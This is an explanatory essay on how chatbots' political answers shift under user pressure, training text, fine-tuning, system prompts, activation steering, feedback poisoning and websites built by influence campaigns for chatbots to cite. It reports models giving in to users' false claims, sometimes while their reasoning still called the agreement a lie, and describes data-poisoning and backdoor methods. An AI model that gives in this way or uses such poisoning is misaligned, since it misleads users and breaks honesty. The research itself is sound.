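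*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, by Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), compares persuasion techniques. One model argued with another for ten rounds, using one technique at a time, to change its answers on moral dilemmas and safety questions. The results depended far more on the model being persuaded than on the technique. GPT-5 changed 73% of its answers when the persuader relied on information and 61% when it appealed to values. Claude Sonnet 4 changed 27% and 23%, and appeals to empathy had slightly more effect on it than information did.

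Some models usually don't give in when a user argues with them. In the debate version, Claude Haiku 4.5 was sycophantic on 8% of topics and Kimi K2 on 24%, while Llama 4 Maverick was sycophantic on 95%. Haiku sometimes overcorrected and argued against whichever side the user took. Individual results are noisy, because two runs of the same conversation got the same verdict only 79% of the time, but the gap between the models is too large to be noise. A developer can therefore train a chatbot to keep its position in an argument, at least for five turns.

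### Longer pressure, and whether facts hold better than values

Five turns may be too few to show how much a model will yield. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025) found that models already yield in the first exchange and do so more as the conversation continues. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) introduced measures of how many turns pass before a model adopts the user's view and how many times it reverses itself. A model that changes its answer for a reason should normally reverse only once, so repeated reversals suggest that it is giving in to pressure.

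*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extended the pressure to 25 turns. A simulated user held a mistaken belief, never conceded, and replied to each answer with a new one-sentence challenge. These challenges could use any of 23 kinds of fallacious argument or simply disagree, so they gave the model little reason to revise its answer. Each question in one set of 100 contained a false factual premise, and each question in another set contained a stereotype about a group. A model "collapsed" when it asserted the premise or stereotype in its own voice as a general truth.

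| Model | False facts: collapsed by turn 5, by turn 25 | Stereotypes: collapsed by turn 5, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51%, 97% | 41%, 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50%, 92% | 30%, 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42%, 74% | 9%, 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25%, 65% | 0%, 20% |

The figures for false facts include cases in which the model never gave the correct answer (between 2% and 8% per model). Claude Sonnet 5 also played the user and judged the answers, so its own results may be biased. A human annotator agreed with its verdicts on 88 of 100 sampled turns.

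In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained for several turns that the sensors detect metal, but at turn 12 it agreed with the user. In its written reasoning, it called agreeing a lie and planned to add a correction, but the reply didn't include one.

When models gave up a correct position, their written reasoning often still contained it. Across the models whose reasoning Tang and colleagues could read, this happened in 50% to 89% of the cases they examined. Written reasoning isn't a complete record of what produces an answer, but these cases look much more like giving in than like revising a view. Models weakened their position after 44% of turns with emotional appeals, compared with 22% for plain disagreement and 20% for appeals to faulty logic. The simulated user chose when to use each tactic,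 so part of that difference may be due to timing.

The models in *SPINE* yielded more on facts than on stereotypes. Most models in the Brazilian test held firm on the shape of the Earth and the causes of climate change, at least under direct questioning, but yielded on euthanasia and online betting. The two results are compatible if a model's firmness depends on how strongly training has reinforced a particular answer. Developers train models not to endorse stereotypes, and Tang and colleagues suggest that no equivalent training teaches a model to defend an ordinary fact about traffic lights. Training may also reinforce well-known scientific conclusions, because they appear often in training data and developers have reason to guard them. In Timoneda's audit, five of the six systems stayed close to the consensus on climate change, and all six condemned Nazism to a user who sympathised with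 it.

Most political questions have neither kind of protection. A chatbot may refuse to say that immigrants are criminals by nature, but give in to the user on how immigration affected a local labour market or how many people a country should admit. On such questions, *a* can start low and rise quickly once the user argues. The futility argument is therefore stronger for users who argue than for users who ask a question and accept the answer.

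### An experiment with real people

Simulated users are more persistent than most people. Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, recruited 266 American adults and assigned each of them one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether high schools should require community service. The participants rated their agreement with a statement about the topic and explained their view. The researchers then put them at random into one of three conditions:

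- a control group read a static statement opposing their view and could search the web;
- a second group debated a standard chatbot, GPT-4o with instructions to oppose their view;
- a third group debated a personalised version, which also received their demographic details, a short self-description, their answers to related survey questions and their initial opinion.

Each debate lasted at least ten minutes and included at least five messages from the participant. Everyone then rated the statement again. To measure the model's final position, the researchers gave GPT-4o the conversation and asked it for a rating and a written argument. Both sets of ratings used a nine-point scale, which the researchers compressed to five points.

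| Condition | Average change in people's rating | Average change in the model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Static statement | 0.75 | 0 |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

After adjusting for topic, Jiang and colleagues found that people's views changed by 0.12 points more with the standard chatbot than with the static statement, and by 0.18 points more with the personalised one. Neither difference was statistically significant. The average gap between the person's position and the model's shrank from about 3.5 points to about 1.7 in both chatbot groups. In 133 of 166 conversations, the gap narrowed without the two sides swapping positions, and in 89 of those the model's position shifted more than the person's. On average, the model moved towards neutral but did not cross to the participant's side.

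The researchers assigned GPT-4o a position that may have differed from its default, so some of its movement could be a return towards that default. The experiment shows that a chatbot instructed to argue a case can soften its position when a person argues back, which matters for directed persuasion. It is weaker evidence about how firmly a chatbot keeps its default political lean.

The finding that people barely moved should also be read with caution. The control group read an opposing argument too, so the study compared a chatbot with a written statement rather than with no argument at all. The measure ignores direction, so someone who moved a point away from the chatbot's position counts the same as someone who moved a point towards it. The estimate is also imprecise. The 95% interval for the standard chatbot runs from roughly −0.2 to +0.5 points on the five-point scale. The upper end is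 equivalent to more than 10 points on a scale of 0 to 100, so the interval could include an effect as large as those in the voter experiments described earlier. The paper's stated sample for analysis is 259 people, but its three groups add up to 249.

The researchers used a classifier to label the types of argument in each message and whether the model's stance shifted in its next reply. The stance shifted after 41% of logical appeals, 40% of personal stories and 40% of emotional appeals. The paper's abstract describes personal stories as the most likely to change a stance, but differences this small don't support that claim for the model. If GPT-4o was weighing the quality of arguments, one might expect logic to work noticeably better than emotion.

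### Where a concession goes

A chatbot's concession stays in the conversation's context, the text the model processes before each reply, so later answers in the same chat tend to build on it. Geng and colleagues define a shift in belief as the difference between a model's answer to a question with an empty context and its answer to the same question after the context has filled up. A model's actions can shift too. After ten rounds of debate, GPT-5 chose a different action in 41% of test tasks.

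Clearing the context removes the shift, as Fried found when he logged in a second time. The model may also lose a concession within a single chat if the conversation becomes longer than it can process. Tang and colleagues had to give their smallest models only the ten most recent turns.

If memory is switched on, ChatGPT might also store a note that Fried blames Senate Democrats for the shutdown. Like the profiles in the previous section, the note would be another cue to his politics. It would not affect answers to anyone else.

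### When developers train on conversations

A conversation can affect a later model if the developer trains that model on it. Under the policies in force in late 2025, OpenAI could train on chats from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opted out, and it could still train on chats that an opted-out user had rated. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking Claude's consumer users for permission to train on their chats, with the permission already switched on in the form. It kept the data of those who agreed for up to five years. Google could use Gemini chats to improve its models while a user's activity setting was on. All three companies excluded most business customers' chats by default.

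Even if a company has permission to train on a chat, the user's opinion won't necessarily spread. Suppose OpenAI trained a model to imitate Fried's unedited conversation, in which the chatbot blames Republicans and then, after six objections, blames Democrats. The model would mainly learn to concede to such objections, so *a* would rise and *b* might hardly change. Training on ratings has a similar effect when users on both sides reward agreement, as the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 suggests.

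An organised group would do better to target the baseline directly. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues prompted a model to produce at random either a normal answer or one containing false information, and gave the false one a thumbs-up. After training on that feedback, the model became more likely to give the false information even to people who had not used that prompt. This was a laboratory test, and a company that screens its feedback for coordinated or repetitive ratings would be harder to influence, though outsiders can't easily check how well companies do this.

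The best-known real case dates from March 2016, when Twitter users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages. Microsoft withdrew it within a day, blaming a coordinated attack. Some of the posts came from a function that repeated what users typed, so it is unclear how much Tay had learned. No one seems to have documented a case of organised users shifting the political lean of a major present-day chatbot through their chats or ratings. Jiang and colleagues warn that coordinated users might do so, but their experiment does not test this because participants talked to a model with fixed weights.

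A single user who wins an argument with a chatbot has almost no effect on what it tells other people. He can change its answer in that conversation, and perhaps the answers he gets later. If the developer trains on his chat, it will be one among those of hundreds of millions of people, and it will teach the model more about conceding than about the issue they argued over, such as immigration. Someone who publishes text that developers collect for pretraining doesn't face the same limit, because that text can change the model's weights without anyone having to win an argument.

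## How political text in training shapes a model's answers

An outsider who wants to change a chatbot's answers for everyone, not just in one conversation, can try to get text into its training data. According to premise 3 of the futility argument, this is wasted effort because the chatbot's adaptation to each user cancels the political lean that the text creates. To test this premise, researchers have to find out whether political text gives a model a lean, and then whether the lean remains once the model has information about the user. The evidence is fairly good on the first question but thin on the second.

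### Six studies of state media

*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2026) traced text shaped by the Chinese government from public training sets to the answers of commercial chatbots. None of the paper's six studies proves on its own that the text changed the answers, and they differ in what they can establish.

| Study | What the researchers examined | Kind of evidence | Models |
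|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How much state-coordinated text a public training set contains | Descriptive | None |
| 2 | Whether models can complete phrases from that text | Descriptive | Older commercial models |
| 3 | Whether extra training on that text changes answers | Causal | Llama-2-13b, a small open model |
| 4 and 5 | Whether questions in Chinese get more favourable answers than the same questions in English | Causal for the language used, correlational for the training text | GPT-3.5 in the human ratings, and other commercial models |
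| 6 | Whether the gap between languages is larger where the press is less free | Correlational | Older commercial models |

The models are old because the paper spent almost a year and a half in review. The researchers write in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that companies have essentially retired all of these models, so they repeated the analyses on recent versions of ChatGPT and Claude and added DeepSeek and Grok. They report that the findings hold.

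The first study searched CulturaX, a public training set made up largely of scraped web text, for runs of words that also appear in two kinds of official text: news articles scripted by the state, and articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, a Communist Party study app. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the set, roughly 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Waight and colleagues found match rates as high as 24% among documents that mention political leaders or institutions. Only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, according to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web*. A developer who excluded those sites would leave most of the material in. The count measures how far the official wording has spread, and some matching pages may quote it without endorsing it.

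Companies don't publish their training data, so the researchers in the second study looked for traces of the text in commercial models. They gave the models the first half of a distinctive official phrase and checked whether they produced the second half. The models did so 3–10% of the time, at least as often as they completed phrases from the general Chinese web. The models had probably been trained on such text, but a model can memorise a slogan without expressing the same view in its other answers.

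The third study, the only one that changed a model's training, continued the pretraining of Llama-2-13b on state-coordinated articles and compared its answers in Chinese with those of the original model. After as few as 6,400 documents, the retrained model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government nearly 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Scripted news had a larger effect than other state media, which had a larger effect than ordinary Chinese web text, so the result isn't just due to training on more Chinese. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the model answered that it is before the extra training and that it is a democracy afterwards. The effect also carried over to other languages, most strongly to those with writing systems similar to Chinese.

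The 80% figure measures how often one answer was more favourable, not by how much. The researchers also warn that recently added documents influence a model more than the rest of its training data, and the official articles were added last in this experiment. In a commercial model, the articles would be scattered through a far larger collection, and the developer would do post-training afterwards.

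The fourth and fifth studies used commercial systems. Nine annotators compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same question, one originally prompted in Chinese and one in English, without knowing which was which. For questions about China, they judged the Chinese-prompted answer more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects, the result was no different from chance, so a general tendency to be more positive in Chinese is unlikely to explain the difference. The same pattern appeared when language models judged answers to real users' questions, and the gap grew with model size.

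The sixth study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of a language's speakers, so that Vietnamese, for example, could stand for Vietnam. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) describes how the researchers compared the models' answers with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index. The less free the press, the more the answers in the national language favoured the government, relative to answers in English. In countries with a very free press there was little difference. A rerun with GPT-5.5 in 38 countries gave the same pattern. However, the correlation can't establish that press control is the cause, because countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways, including how much text their citizens put online and what those citizens say they think of the government.

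Margaret Roberts, one of the researchers, told UC San Diego that the results are not evidence that AI companies set out to please these governments, or that the governments ran their media with chatbots in mind. Chinese regulations do, however, require companies to restrict politically sensitive content, as *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes. A favourable answer from DeepSeek could therefore come from its training data, deliberate restriction or both, so the results for American models are more informative about the effect of training text.

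The six studies are good evidence that political text can move a model's baseline, *b* in the earlier arithmetic. They are weaker evidence about what a campaign could do. The Chinese state has shaped its country's media for decades, and other websites repeat its wording on millions of pages. A pressure group can't do the same in English for its views on immigration, and it would also compete with a much larger volume of other writing. It may do better with websites built for chatbots to cite, which can influence answers through retrieval without any training.

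### When the language is also a clue to the user

A question in Chinese makes a model draw on what it learned from Chinese text, but it is also evidence that the user speaks Chinese. If the model answers as though Chinese speakers want to hear good things about their government, part of the gap between languages is position adaptation rather than a lean from training. Unlike the audits of commercial models, the third study avoids this problem, because the original and the retrained model received the same questions in the same language.

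Researchers could separate the two explanations by varying the user's language and stated nationality independently. One user would write in English and say she is a Chinese citizen, while another would write in Chinese and say he is a Canadian student. If the model gave the favourable answers to everyone who wrote in Chinese, the training text would be the more likely cause. If it gave them to the Chinese citizen in either language, the more likely cause would be adaptation to the user.

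Even the second result would fit poorly with the futility argument, which assumes that adaptation works against the lean that outsiders create. Here adaptation and the lean would push in the same direction, because the people most likely to ask in Chinese are also the people whose government shaped the Chinese text.

Answers also differ between languages on questions unrelated to any particular government. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, gave the Political Compass Test to seven open models in 14 languages, wording each request in 11 ways. For the larger of two Aya-Expanse models, 53 of the 91 possible language pairs differed significantly on the social scale and 44 on the economic scale, compared with 16 and 13 for the smallest Qwen model. English answers were among the most left-wing and libertarian, while the smaller Aya-Expanse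 model's Turkish answers fell in the authoritarian right quadrant.

Larger models generally gave more left-libertarian answers, but this trend did not hold in Slovenian, Turkish, Polish or Persian. Slovenia and Poland have a much freer press than Turkey or Iran, so press control can't fully explain the differences between languages. Translation and the amount and type of text available in each language may also matter, and a forced-choice questionnaire exaggerates small differences. A Polish speaker who asks about immigration first in Polish and then in English could still get different answers without mentioning her politics.

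### Fine-tuning on political examples

People with more access to a model can deliberately give it a political lean. The methods differ mainly in who can use them and how many users they affect.

| Method | Who can use it | Whose answers it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing text that enters pretraining | Anyone, but the volume needed may be large | Everyone who uses a model trained on it |
| Fine-tuning | The developer, a customer who pays for the service, or anyone with an open model | Users of that copy of the model |
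| System prompt | The developer or an operator | Users of that service |
| Changing internal activations | Whoever runs the model and can access its inner workings | Users of that installation |

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. According to Gurgurov and colleagues, Rozado (2024) found that a limited amount of politically aligned text could steer a model's answers, and Agiza and colleagues confirmed this the same year with a form of fine-tuning that takes less computing power. Chen and colleagues (2024) showed that fine-tuning a model on openly political examples about some topics also changed its answers on others.

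Training examples that don't look political can still shift a model's political answers. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics. One set of answers favoured free markets and low public spending, another leaned left, and a third was balanced, all in dry academic prose. The researchers then asked about subjects the examples never mentioned, such as criminal justice and the environment, and a judging model scored the answers. The version trained on right-leaning economics moved right on most of these subjects, and the left-leaning version moved left by a similar amount. Even answers about holidays and food shifted, while answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed.

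Slanted answers on ordinary business topics had nearly as much effect. Fine-tuning on 62 answers about practical finance produced around three-quarters of the shift, and 50 answers about workplace policy, written from a diversity consultant's perspective, produced about 90% of the leftward shift. A company could therefore give its customer-service chatbot a political lean without intending to.

Some results suggest that the model had learned to answer like a certain type of person, not just to express a set of economic opinions. When Graham and colleagues asked open questions, such as what the model thought of a particular social group, 28% of the answers from the right-leaning economics version contained extreme content, compared with none from the original model. But the same kind of training made models more likely to choose a right turn over a left one and to stir clockwise. No political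 view implies a preference for turning right, so at least part of the shift seems to come from associations between words.

The average shift was also smaller than the extreme examples suggest. On a separate set of American survey questions, where a higher score means answers closer to Democrats', the original model scored 0.05, the right-leaning version 0.01 and the left-leaning version 0.07. The experiment on Gemma 3, an open model, found weaker effects in the same directions. Mixing in an equal amount of general training material roughly halved the leftward shift, and the rightward shift was significant in only two of ten subject areas. Commercial training mixes material on a much larger scale, so a small slanted set inside it would probably have less effect.

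A developer can also give a model a political lean without writing any political answers, if most of the ratings used in training come from one side. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training two copies of a model on simulated feedback, one from an audience that was 90% Democratic and the other from an audience that was 90% Republican. The simulated raters always preferred the answer most popular in their party. The researchers then asked both copies 160 new questions, and repeated the whole procedure five times for each of three models.

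The two copies chose different answers on 41% of the questions for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12% for Mistral-7B. Some of that disagreement may be random, and the researchers didn't measure how much by training two copies on the same feedback. The direction of the difference is harder to explain by chance, because in all five runs for every model, the copy with the Democratic audience gave answers that Democrats favoured more.

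To find out whether the lean spread to other topics, the researchers removed one of four subject areas, such as the one combining culture, identity and immigration, from the training questions and tested the models on that area alone. Qwen kept between two-thirds and just over four-fifths of its political gap, depending on the wording of the prompt. Mistral's lean carried over reliably only to economic policy and welfare, and the direction of GPT-OSS's differences varied between subjects. A lean learned from feedback on taxes may therefore affect what a chatbot says about immigration, depending on the model.

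The researchers chose strong training and very one-sided audiences to make the mechanism visible. With weaker training, the copies of Qwen and Mistral disagreed on only 3–4% of the questions. In a separate experiment with a smaller Qwen model, drawing all the feedback from the general population instead of two audiences cut disagreement from 32% to 4%. A developer that pools ratings from users on both sides would mostly avoid the problem.

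Chatbots may attract politically different audiences. Törnberg and colleagues cite an experiment with 1,884 Americans in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when the researchers paid them for accurate answers. In a computer simulation based partly on those choices, models that started with slightly different politics attracted different users, learned from them and moved further apart. This happened only when users responded strongly enough to political fit and models to feedback. It could happen to real chatbots, but it isn't known to have happened to Grok or Claude.

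### Instructions and changes inside the model

The system prompt is the easiest political setting to change, because an operator can edit it in minutes without any training. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces the one xAI deployed with Grok 4. That prompt allowed the model to disregard a user who tried to force a partisan answer or a particular format on a subjective political question, and to look for a non-partisan view instead. An instruction like this targets both *a*, the degree of adaptation, and *b*. Another operator could use a system prompt to ask for a conservative or a socialist assistant.

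The effect of such an instruction depends on the test. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi and colleagues found that system prompts had little effect on most models' yes-or-no answers. Written answers seem to change more. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, five models wrote comments on the news after a system prompt gave them a left-wing, centrist or right-wing persona. The persona accounted for 25% of the variation in DeepSeek-V3.1's political scores and about 21% for Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, more than the user's identity did. For o4-mini it accounted for 11%, less than the user's identity. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) gave seven open models 200,000 invented personas and found that larger models shifted more widely and towards more extreme positions. More capable models may therefore be easier to steer by instruction.

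An instruction to take a political side applies to any subject the user raises, but slanted examples in a prompt have less effect on subjects they don't cover. Graham and colleagues put five of their economics answers into GPT-4.1's system prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. The model's answers on economics shifted almost as much as after fine-tuning, but the right-leaning examples had little effect on other subjects. Both instructions and examples work only while the operator keeps them in the prompt, and they don't affect people who use the same model through another service.

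The last method changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers collect the activations for left-wing and right-wing statements, find the direction in which they differ, and shift the activations along it while the model writes. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to find such a direction in the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. When one Republican and one Democratic tweet were picked at random, their scores along this direction ranked them correctly about 94% of the time. Strengthening or removing the partisan component while the model was generating text systematically shifted what it wrote.

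Gurgurov and colleagues used a related technique to shift models' answers on the Political Compass Test in English, Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. The test covers religion, sex, the economy and other subjects, so the effect isn't confined to one issue. Ordinary ChatGPT users and campaigns that publish articles can't use this method. The method matters mainly because a developer, or a government running its own copy of an open model, could use it to shift the model's answers without leaving a visible instruction in the prompt.

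Tam concludes that partisan bias is a structural property of how models encode information about their users. But the experiment used politicians' tweets, and it shows that the model represents the politics of a text. It leaves open whether the model uses the same internal direction to represent the person asking, which matters for premise 3. If the model does, a developer who weakened that direction might reduce both its political lean and its adaptation to users.

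### Training for even-handedness

Companies also work against political slant, and their post-training has an advantage over anything an outsider publishes because it comes after pretraining. Gurgurov and colleagues summarise an early study by Santurkar and colleagues (2023), which used American survey questions and found that models leaned conservative after pretraining and that training on human ratings made them lean left. The change was probably unintended, but it supports Scott Alexander's prediction that alignment will dominate training data.

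The results on state media count against a strong version of that prediction. GPT-5.5 has been through years of improvements in post-training, but its answers about governments still depend on the language of the question. This may be because developers check answers about American controversies in English much more carefully than answers about Turkmenistan in Turkmen. If so, outside text is most likely to still influence a model's answers after post-training on subjects and in languages that developers neglect, and is unlikely to do so on abortion or immigration in English.

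OpenAI and Anthropic both published evaluations of political bias in 2025. As Timoneda describes them, OpenAI wrote each of about 500 prompts in five versions with different political slants and graded the answers for bias. Anthropic used pairs of prompts that ask for opposing positions. One prompt might ask for an essay in favour of lower immigration and the other for an essay in favour of higher immigration, and an even-handed model would write both equally well.

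These tests catch a chatbot that refuses one side's request or argues one side's case badly, but they are less suited to finding position adaptation. A chatbot that mirrored its users would write an excellent essay for each side and pass the paired test. OpenAI's slanted versions should reveal some adaptation, because a loaded question hints at the user's views, but both evaluations stop after one answer and neither focuses on who the user is. A chatbot could do well on them and still give in to a user over several turns, as many did in the experiments on user pressure.

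Independent work fills some of this gap. The 13-model study of identity and opinion based its categories of bias partly on OpenAI's and applied them to answers for users with known politics. The share of comments that left out one side's facts rose from 9% when the models had no information about the user to 39% when the user gave both a profile and an opinion. An evaluation without any user information would therefore have made the models look much more balanced than they were with users who gave both. Timoneda's own audit found that GPT-5.5's answers on abortion depended on the user to a comparable degree, while most of the other systems avoided the question.

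An average can also hide a slant. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, asked 43 models how they would vote on 1,221 bills in Congress, how they would rule in Supreme Court cases and how they would answer 46 survey questions, and compared the results with the choices of real politicians, judges and voters. Many models looked moderate overall because strong positions on different topics cancelled out. On one issue a model might stand to the left of committed Democrats, and on the next to the right of committed Republicans. A user who asks only about immigration gets the model's position on immigration, so a moderate overall score would not tell her much. (Whether such a lean changes anyone's mind is a separate matter, and in the same paper only models with instructions to argue a side did so.)

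A model's baseline political lean is hard to determine. Timoneda cites an audit by Sakhawat and colleagues (2026) that placed 25 of 26 models in the left-libertarian quadrant of the Political Compass. But Törnberg and Schimmel propose that models tailor such answers to the academic they assume is asking. If so, a model trained to score as neutral on a standard questionnaire could lean right when talking to other people.

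### Varying the training and the user together

To test premise 3 directly, researchers would train models to have different political leans and then vary the user's identity. No one seems to have published such an experiment. Törnberg and colleagues already have suitable models, the copies with Democratic and Republican audiences, but tested them without including any information about the user.

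Suppose that on the earlier scale from −100 to +100, where positive numbers mean more restrictive views on immigration, the two copies stand at −30 and +10 when they know nothing about the user. A user at +60 then reveals his politics. The formula from the first section gives these answers:

| Adaptation (a) | Copy with Democratic audience | Copy with Republican audience | Gap between the copies |
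|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −30 | +10 | 40 |
| 0.5 | +15 | +35 | 20 |
| 1 | +60 | +60 | 0 |

Premise 3 would be right if the gap disappeared. If the gap shrank to 20, half of the trained lean would remain, even though both copies had moved well towards the user's views. The researchers would need to include users from both political sides, because the trained lean might remain with one group and not the other.

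The closest existing test put personas in the system prompt. If cues about the user cancelled the persona's lean, the persona would affect answers only when the model knew nothing about the user, which would appear as a large statistical interaction between persona and user. Across the five models, the largest interaction explained 4.2% of the variation in political scores, and most explained less than 2%. The persona and the user cues each shifted the answers, and neither did much to reduce the other's effect. This is evidence against premise 3, but a lean from an instruction may be harder to override than one from training. The instruction is present in every conversation, whereas a lean from pretraining is a tendency that other text can more easily outweigh.

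Training may also change how much a model adapts. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on accurate food-safety advice rewritten in the tone of a wellness magazine. On a scale from 0 to 1, its pushback against users with dangerous false beliefs fell from 0.74 to 0.58. The training text made the model more agreeable, although none of it was about agreeing with people. Slanted political text might likewise raise or lower *a*, in which case the change in the baseline would not be enough to predict a campaign's effect.

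In an exploratory experiment, Törnberg and colleagues trained models on balanced feedback in which each example stated whether the user was a Democrat or a Republican. Mistral learned to give the two groups different answers on about 19–24% of new questions, and Qwen on only 3–4%. The order was reversed in their main experiment, where one-sided feedback shifted Qwen the most and Mistral the least. If this pattern were general, the models that take on a political lean most readily would adapt least to the user, so their lean would probably persist. But the pattern rests on a single training run for each model, and GPT-OSS fit it less clearly.

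## Political material written for chatbots to find on the web

Outsiders can influence a chatbot's answers without waiting for its developer to train a new model, because a web page can affect answers within days of publication if the chatbot's search finds it. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, questioned six chatbots in mid-July 2026 about false stories from foreign governments. The newest of these stories had first appeared that month.

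Reaching chatbots through their training data is much slower, because a developer has to collect the text, train a model on it and release that model. It is also harder to trace. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports finding pages from Russian and Chinese influence networks in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use for pretraining. In some cases, researchers could prompt the open model Llama 3.1 405B to reproduce such pages almost word for word. This does not show whether the pages change the model's answers to ordinary questions.

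Companies can also undo the effect of a retrieved page more easily than that of political text in training. After NPR showed Microsoft some questions on which Bing's AI summaries had failed, Bing stopped producing summaries for them. A retrieved page changes the baseline *b* in the earlier arithmetic only for questions that lead the chatbot to retrieve it, whereas political text in training can change *b* for a whole subject.

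### Israel's contracts

Two Israeli campaigns are unusually well documented because the US Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who do publicity in the United States for a foreign government to file their contracts and materials with the Justice Department.

In August 2025 Israel hired Clock Tower X, a consultancy run by Brad Parscale, a former campaign manager for Donald Trump. Responsible Statecraft, an online foreign policy magazine, reported that for $6 million the firm promised to have its content shown at least 50 million times a month, with at least 80% of the content aimed at Generation Z. It also promised websites that would "deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". According to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*, the client would judge the firm by the "sentiment movement" among people it reached. The terms quoted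 in these reports include a numerical target for how often content is shown, but not for chatbot answers.

The payment goes through Havas, a French advertising group. In a June 2026 filing, Clock Tower X (2026) names Havas Media Network as its client under a formal written contract. Reports disagree about the total price. Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* describes a $46.5 million contract with Parscale's firm, while Arab News, citing Politico, gives that figure for a wider campaign that included the firm.

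In Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026), Parscale's team says it built nine websites because he thought chatbots were drawing mostly on anti-Israel sources. The team also simulated which content the chatbots would be most likely to use. The Washington Examiner counted 11 sites, each with its own name and apparent speciality, such as trade or fact-checking, and a notice that Clock Tower X runs it for the State of Israel. Parscale told the newspaper that he was correcting false Iranian claims and that his filings were public. Drop Site reports that most of the sites averaged a few hundred visitors a month. Such low traffic is consistent with sites meant for chatbots rather than people, but many unsuccessful websites also have few visitors.

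The Hanover Institute for Public Policy presents itself as a think tank, but Piro, an American advertising agency, created it as a subcontractor of Havas. Novara Media's *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* reports that more than 100 anonymous articles appeared on the site within a week. Many of the titles are questions. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* describes a $900,000 invoice and paperwork that lists the aim as educating the American public with factual material. The filings don't list influencing chatbots as an aim. Politico inferred that aim from the articles' format, according to Politis' *Politico Probe Examines Israeli Effort to Shape AI Responses on Gaza*.

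*Do the Rothschilds Control the World's Banks?* (Hanover Institute for Public Policy, 2026), one of the filed articles, reports putting the same 20 questions about this antisemitic conspiracy theory to ChatGPT and to Reddit's search. ChatGPT rejected the theory every time, while the Reddit results affirmed it about seven to one. The theory is false, so the article's main point is correct. However, a campaign can also influence chatbots' answers by planting accurate articles that all favour one side, and a test that looks only for false claims would miss this.

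### Whether the sites changed any answers

Journalists who looked for these sites in chatbots' answers got conflicting results. The Washington Examiner couldn't get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite a Clock Tower site, but Drop Site found such citations in answers from two chatbots, including Microsoft Copilot. According to Arab News, ChatGPT and Perplexity cited the Hanover Institute when Politico asked them neutral questions. Novara then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity similar questions and got no Hanover citations.

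Drop Site concluded that Israel's campaign was working. Democracy Now!'s *Trump's Former Campaign Manager Working to Influence How AI Chatbots Talk* (2026) describes a query in which Drop Site asked a chatbot whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States. The chatbot answered "Yes", with a Clock Tower site as its top source. But it might have given the same answer without that site. Arab News is more careful, saying that the Hanover citations don't demonstrate any systematic change in the answers.

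Researchers can test whether a site changes a chatbot's answers by asking the same question many times, with the site available and with it blocked. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) reports a small test of this kind on Russian sites in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). It blocked 191 sites from Claude's search results and compared 34 matched answers. The sites turned up for 30 of the answers without the block and for one with it, but similar numbers of answers agreed with the Russian claim, 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to rule out an effect, and Claude may have found the same claims on other sites. Even so, the result shows why counting citations is a poor way to measure influence.

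A journalist's report based on a single query is also unreliable, because a chatbot's answers to the same question vary. GDI asked the French model Mistral Large eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. One answer was that there was no evidence of this, and another presented it as fact.

Citations can also understate influence. Claude sometimes searched the web in a way that produced no citations, so GDI had to work out from the text which sources Claude had used.

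Some chatbots mention a site's sponsor when users ask about the site by name. Drop Site News asked chatbots for the latest news from Paxpoint, a Clock Tower site. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned the Israeli sponsorship, but Perplexity and Copilot did not. A user who asks about Gaza without naming the site may not get the same warning.

Drop Site also cites an Anthropic experiment in which about 250 documents were enough to plant a "backdoor" in a model during training. The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a particular phrase, which is much easier than changing what it says about a heavily reported war.

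### Russian networks and data voids

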